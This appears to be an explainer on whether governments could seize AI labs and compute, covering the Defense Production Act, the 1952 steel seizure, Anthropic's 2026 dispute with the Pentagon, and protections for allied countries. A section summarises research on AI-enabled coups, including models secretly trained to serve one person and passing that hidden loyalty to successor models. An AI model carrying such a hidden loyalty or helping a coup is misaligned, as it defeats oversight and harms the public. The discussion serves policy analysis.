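The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the United States will move through these measures gradually. AI companies would come to resemble arms manufacturers, which are privately owned but depend on the government and must put its needs first in a crisis. Outright nationalisation would probably require a shock, such as a catastrophic cyberattack or a war.

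The Defense Production Act of 1950, the main American law on priority orders, lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Suppose the government ordered 60% of a data centre's capacity for military use. The company would keep the building and get paid, but its other customers would have to share the remaining 40%. Those customers couldn't claim damages, because the Act protects companies that break a contract to obey such an order. The government would get much of what a seizure offers.

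The Act has limits. A company can resist an order for something it doesn't normally supply, according to Fine Day Radio's *Pentagon Issues Friday Deadline to AI Company Amid Cold War-Era Law Threat*. Congress must also renew the Act periodically, and it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless renewed. The Act once let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

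Other laws still let the government take custody in narrower circumstances. Under a 1948 conscription law, the president can take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill an order for the armed forces. During a war or the threat of one, he can take control of communications facilities. Congress wrote both powers long before AI data centres existed, so courts would have to decide whether either power covers them. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes.

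China's government faces fewer obstacles. A 2010 law lets it requisition civilian property once it has ordered a defence mobilisation, and a 2017 law obliges companies to help with intelligence work. No Chinese court is independent enough to overrule the Communist Party's leaders. But The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to seize AI companies, because it can already steer them with licences, government contracts and access to compute. A takeover might also drive away the engineers who make the companies valuable. The Review expects harsher measures if an indispensable company resisted guidance, or in a crisis over Taiwan.

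### The steel mills of 1952

The best-known case of an American court reversing a government takeover concerns steel. In early 1952 the United States was fighting in Korea, and steelworkers were preparing to strike for higher pay. The steel companies refused to raise wages unless the government let them raise prices. On 8 April, hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government.

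Truman told Congress about the seizure the next day and said it could overrule him, but Congress took no action. The companies sued. A district judge, David Pine, ruled against the government on 29 April, but an appeals court suspended his order while the Supreme Court considered the case. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the seizure was unlawful.

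Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised this seizure. Being commander-in-chief did not entitle Truman to take private property to stop a labour dispute from halting production. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in such disputes, and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president is strongest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its wishes. The three dissenters thought the war justified keeping the mills open until Congress could decide.

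Truman returned the mills the same day. The workers then went on strike for 53 days.

Truman obeyed the Court even though it had no soldiers to enforce its ruling. He or his predecessor and ally, Franklin Roosevelt, had appointed all nine justices, so party loyalty didn't decide the case. Truman was unpopular and had already announced that he would not run again. He wanted the steel for the war, but losing the mills didn't threaten his hold on office. Returning them was also easy, because the owners' managers had never left and no troops were guarding the gates.

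An earlier president, Abraham Lincoln, did not obey the chief justice. In 1861 Roger Taney ruled that only Congress, not the president, could suspend prisoners' right to challenge their detention. The prisoner in the case, John Merryman, was in an army fort in Baltimore. Soldiers turned away the marshal Taney sent, and the army held Merryman for several more weeks. Two cases can't prove much, but physical custody mattered in both. A court can reverse a seizure more easily if the government has left the owner's people in place.

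Court delays would be a bigger problem with compute than they were with steel. The steel case took 55 days from seizure to final ruling, which is very fast for the Supreme Court. In that time, a government that seized 100,000 H100s could have finished 95% of a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and one that seized Colossus 2 could have finished ten runs of that size. Returning the data center would not undo the training, so a court order that stopped the work within days would do more good than a final ruling months later.

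Courts often take much longer. In May 2025 the Energy Department used emergency powers to keep open a Michigan coal plant that was about to close. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down such an order, and in December 2026 it refused to reconsider (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*).

*Youngstown* also protects owners only from a president who acts without Congress. If Congress authorises a takeover, the owner may be entitled only to compensation.

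### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tried to change an AI company's terms without taking its property. Anthropic was one of four companies that had won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses".

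According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree on 24 February. If it refused, he would either exclude the company from the military's supply chain by declaring it a risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

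Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, but Hegseth did not use the Defense Production Act.

The two designations went to different courts, which reached different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures within three weeks of Anthropic's lawsuit. In August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to order a general boycott. She rejected a claim based on *Youngstown* because Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, but a government has much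 less freedom to take over a company's property than to stop buying from it.

In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse authorised military tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges in the majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using it.

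On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely and points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favor of the executive.

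The government has a serious argument, because an army needs to know its equipment will work and voters didn't elect Anthropic to decide how the armed forces operate. The conservative America First Policy Institute made a similar case against Lin's decision in a statement by Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. But 17 former national security officials warned that the appeals court's ruling would let any administration punish companies that fell out of favour, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

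Anthropic kept its two restrictions but risked losing billions of dollars in revenue. A company with fewer other customers might have given in. The government's leverage was also limited because agencies still wanted Anthropic's newest models. Judge Lin's court noted that agencies were discussing the cybersecurity model Mythos with Anthropic soon after declaring the company a risk.

Seizing Anthropic's data centres wouldn't have directly solved the Pentagon's problem. The Pentagon already had copies of Claude on systems that Anthropic could not see into, alter or switch off. The only barriers to the forbidden uses were a contract and whatever the model had learned to refuse. To change what the model refused, the Pentagon needed either Anthropic's engineers or enough expertise to retrain the model without them.

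### Could AI help a small group seize the state?

The need for willing people has helped protect countries from coups, as well as companies from governments. A coup has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and many coups fail because too many of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could weaken this protection. If AI could do these people's work, a president, a general or the head of an AI company might need only a handful of supporters to seize power.

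Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it. A plot involving 500 people would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while one involving ten would have about a 90% chance.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are particularly worried about three risks. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey them personally. Someone could also train a model to serve someone secretly, and the model might pass that loyalty on to successors it helped build. Finally, a few people could have sole access to AI that was exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

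Under one set of proposals, developers would train models to refuse to help with coups, and would let outsiders test the models for hidden loyalties. Developers would also protect models against tampering and share powerful capabilities with several groups, so that no one group has a decisive advantage. Governments would write similar rules into their contracts, require military AI to follow the law instead of one leader's orders, and buy it from more than one supplier.

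These safeguards partly conflict with the Pentagon's position. A coup is never a lawful use, so a model that refused to assist one would still meet the Pentagon's demand. But a president attempting a coup would claim to be acting legally, and the model would have to reject that claim to refuse him. The appeals court counted built-in restrictions as evidence that a supplier could be a security risk, which may make companies reluctant to include them.

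Whoever holds both the model weights and the chips may also be able to retrain the models to stop refusing. Who controls the compute therefore matters for this kind of coup, and merging the leading companies into one state project could make such a coup easier. States might use shared cryptographic keys to control each other's chips, and the same method could work inside one country. For example, large training runs could require approval from Congress as well as the president.

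The urgency of this risk depends on how much AI can do without people. A coup still needs people to hold buildings and arrest opponents, and no country has enough autonomous weapons to replace its army. The danger would grow as armies automated.

### When might a takeover be justified?

Governments take control of private property in emergencies for good reasons. In April 2025 the Chinese owner of British Steel was about to close Britain's last two blast furnaces, which are very hard to restart once they cool. Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that day letting ministers take control of the works, though the Chinese company still owned them. The law was controversial, but elected representatives had approved the takeover in public, unlike the steel seizure of 1952.

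Similar emergencies could arise with compute, so leaving it in private hands isn't automatically safer. A company might refuse to stop a dangerous training run, or lose control of a model that was attacking other computers. During a war, hospitals and air defences might need processing capacity that advertisers were using. A company's leaders could also be the ones attempting a coup, in which case the government would have to take over their data centres to stop them.

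A law that banned every takeover would therefore be unwise, and governments would probably ignore it in a real emergency. It would be better to specify who can authorise a takeover and what they may do with the compute. Emergency laws usually limit how long a power lasts, but a 60-day limit would still leave time to finish a very large training run, so the law should also limit how the compute is used. For instance, a government that took over a data centre to stop a dangerous model should not be free to run that model itself.

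### What could other countries obtain?

A foreign country that rents American compute has few rights if the US government takes over that compute. Many close allies are in this position. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no large, publicly known clusters of AI chips in operation, and that Europe's major reported sites together seem to have less compute than the single site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

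The most obvious protection is a promise of access. Governments already exchange such promises for military supplies. The Pentagon has arrangements with more than fifteen countries that let each side ask the other to prioritise its defence orders. Extending these arrangements to compute would be fairly simple, but the American government would still decide whose orders came first.

The Covid pandemic tested such promises. India's Serum Institute had agreed to supply vaccines to COVAX, a programme for poorer countries. When infections surged in India in spring 2021, the government stopped most vaccine exports, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. Canada did better in April 2020, when the Trump administration asked the manufacturer 3M to stop exporting masks there. American hospitals relied on Canadian nurses who crossed the border to work, and on Canadian pulp for medical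 supplies. Within days, the administration and 3M reached a deal that let the exports continue. Canada's ability to retaliate probably helped more than any written guarantee would have.

Foreign inspectors could report whether the government was using the site for the stated emergency, though they couldn't stop a takeover. The Cairo Review warns that China and the United States each tend to see the other's growing control over AI companies as preparation for war. Inspectors could make that mistake less likely. Washington would probably admit foreign inspectors only if its own could visit Chinese sites, so smaller countries would have to rely on what the two powers chose to tell them.

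Compute on a country's own soil is the most dependable of these protections, because American police can't enter the building. It can be smaller than what the country rents abroad. If a country uses 100 units of compute and its hospitals, power grid and armed forces need 20, 20 units at home would keep them running. The country would also need models that nobody could withdraw, such as those whose weights anyone can download. The Cairo Review predicts that American restrictions will make Chinese models of this kind more attractive abroad.

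A country has to build this reserve before a crisis. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large site takes 34 months from approval to operation in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The country would also have to replace the chips every few years, mostly with new ones from American companies, so the US government could let the reserve become obsolete by blocking those sales, without seizing anything.

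South Korea could promise the United States a steady supply of high-bandwidth memory in exchange for guaranteed compute, and slow deliveries if Washington broke the deal. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. But like Taiwan, South Korea relies on American protection, so it would hesitate to carry out that threat.
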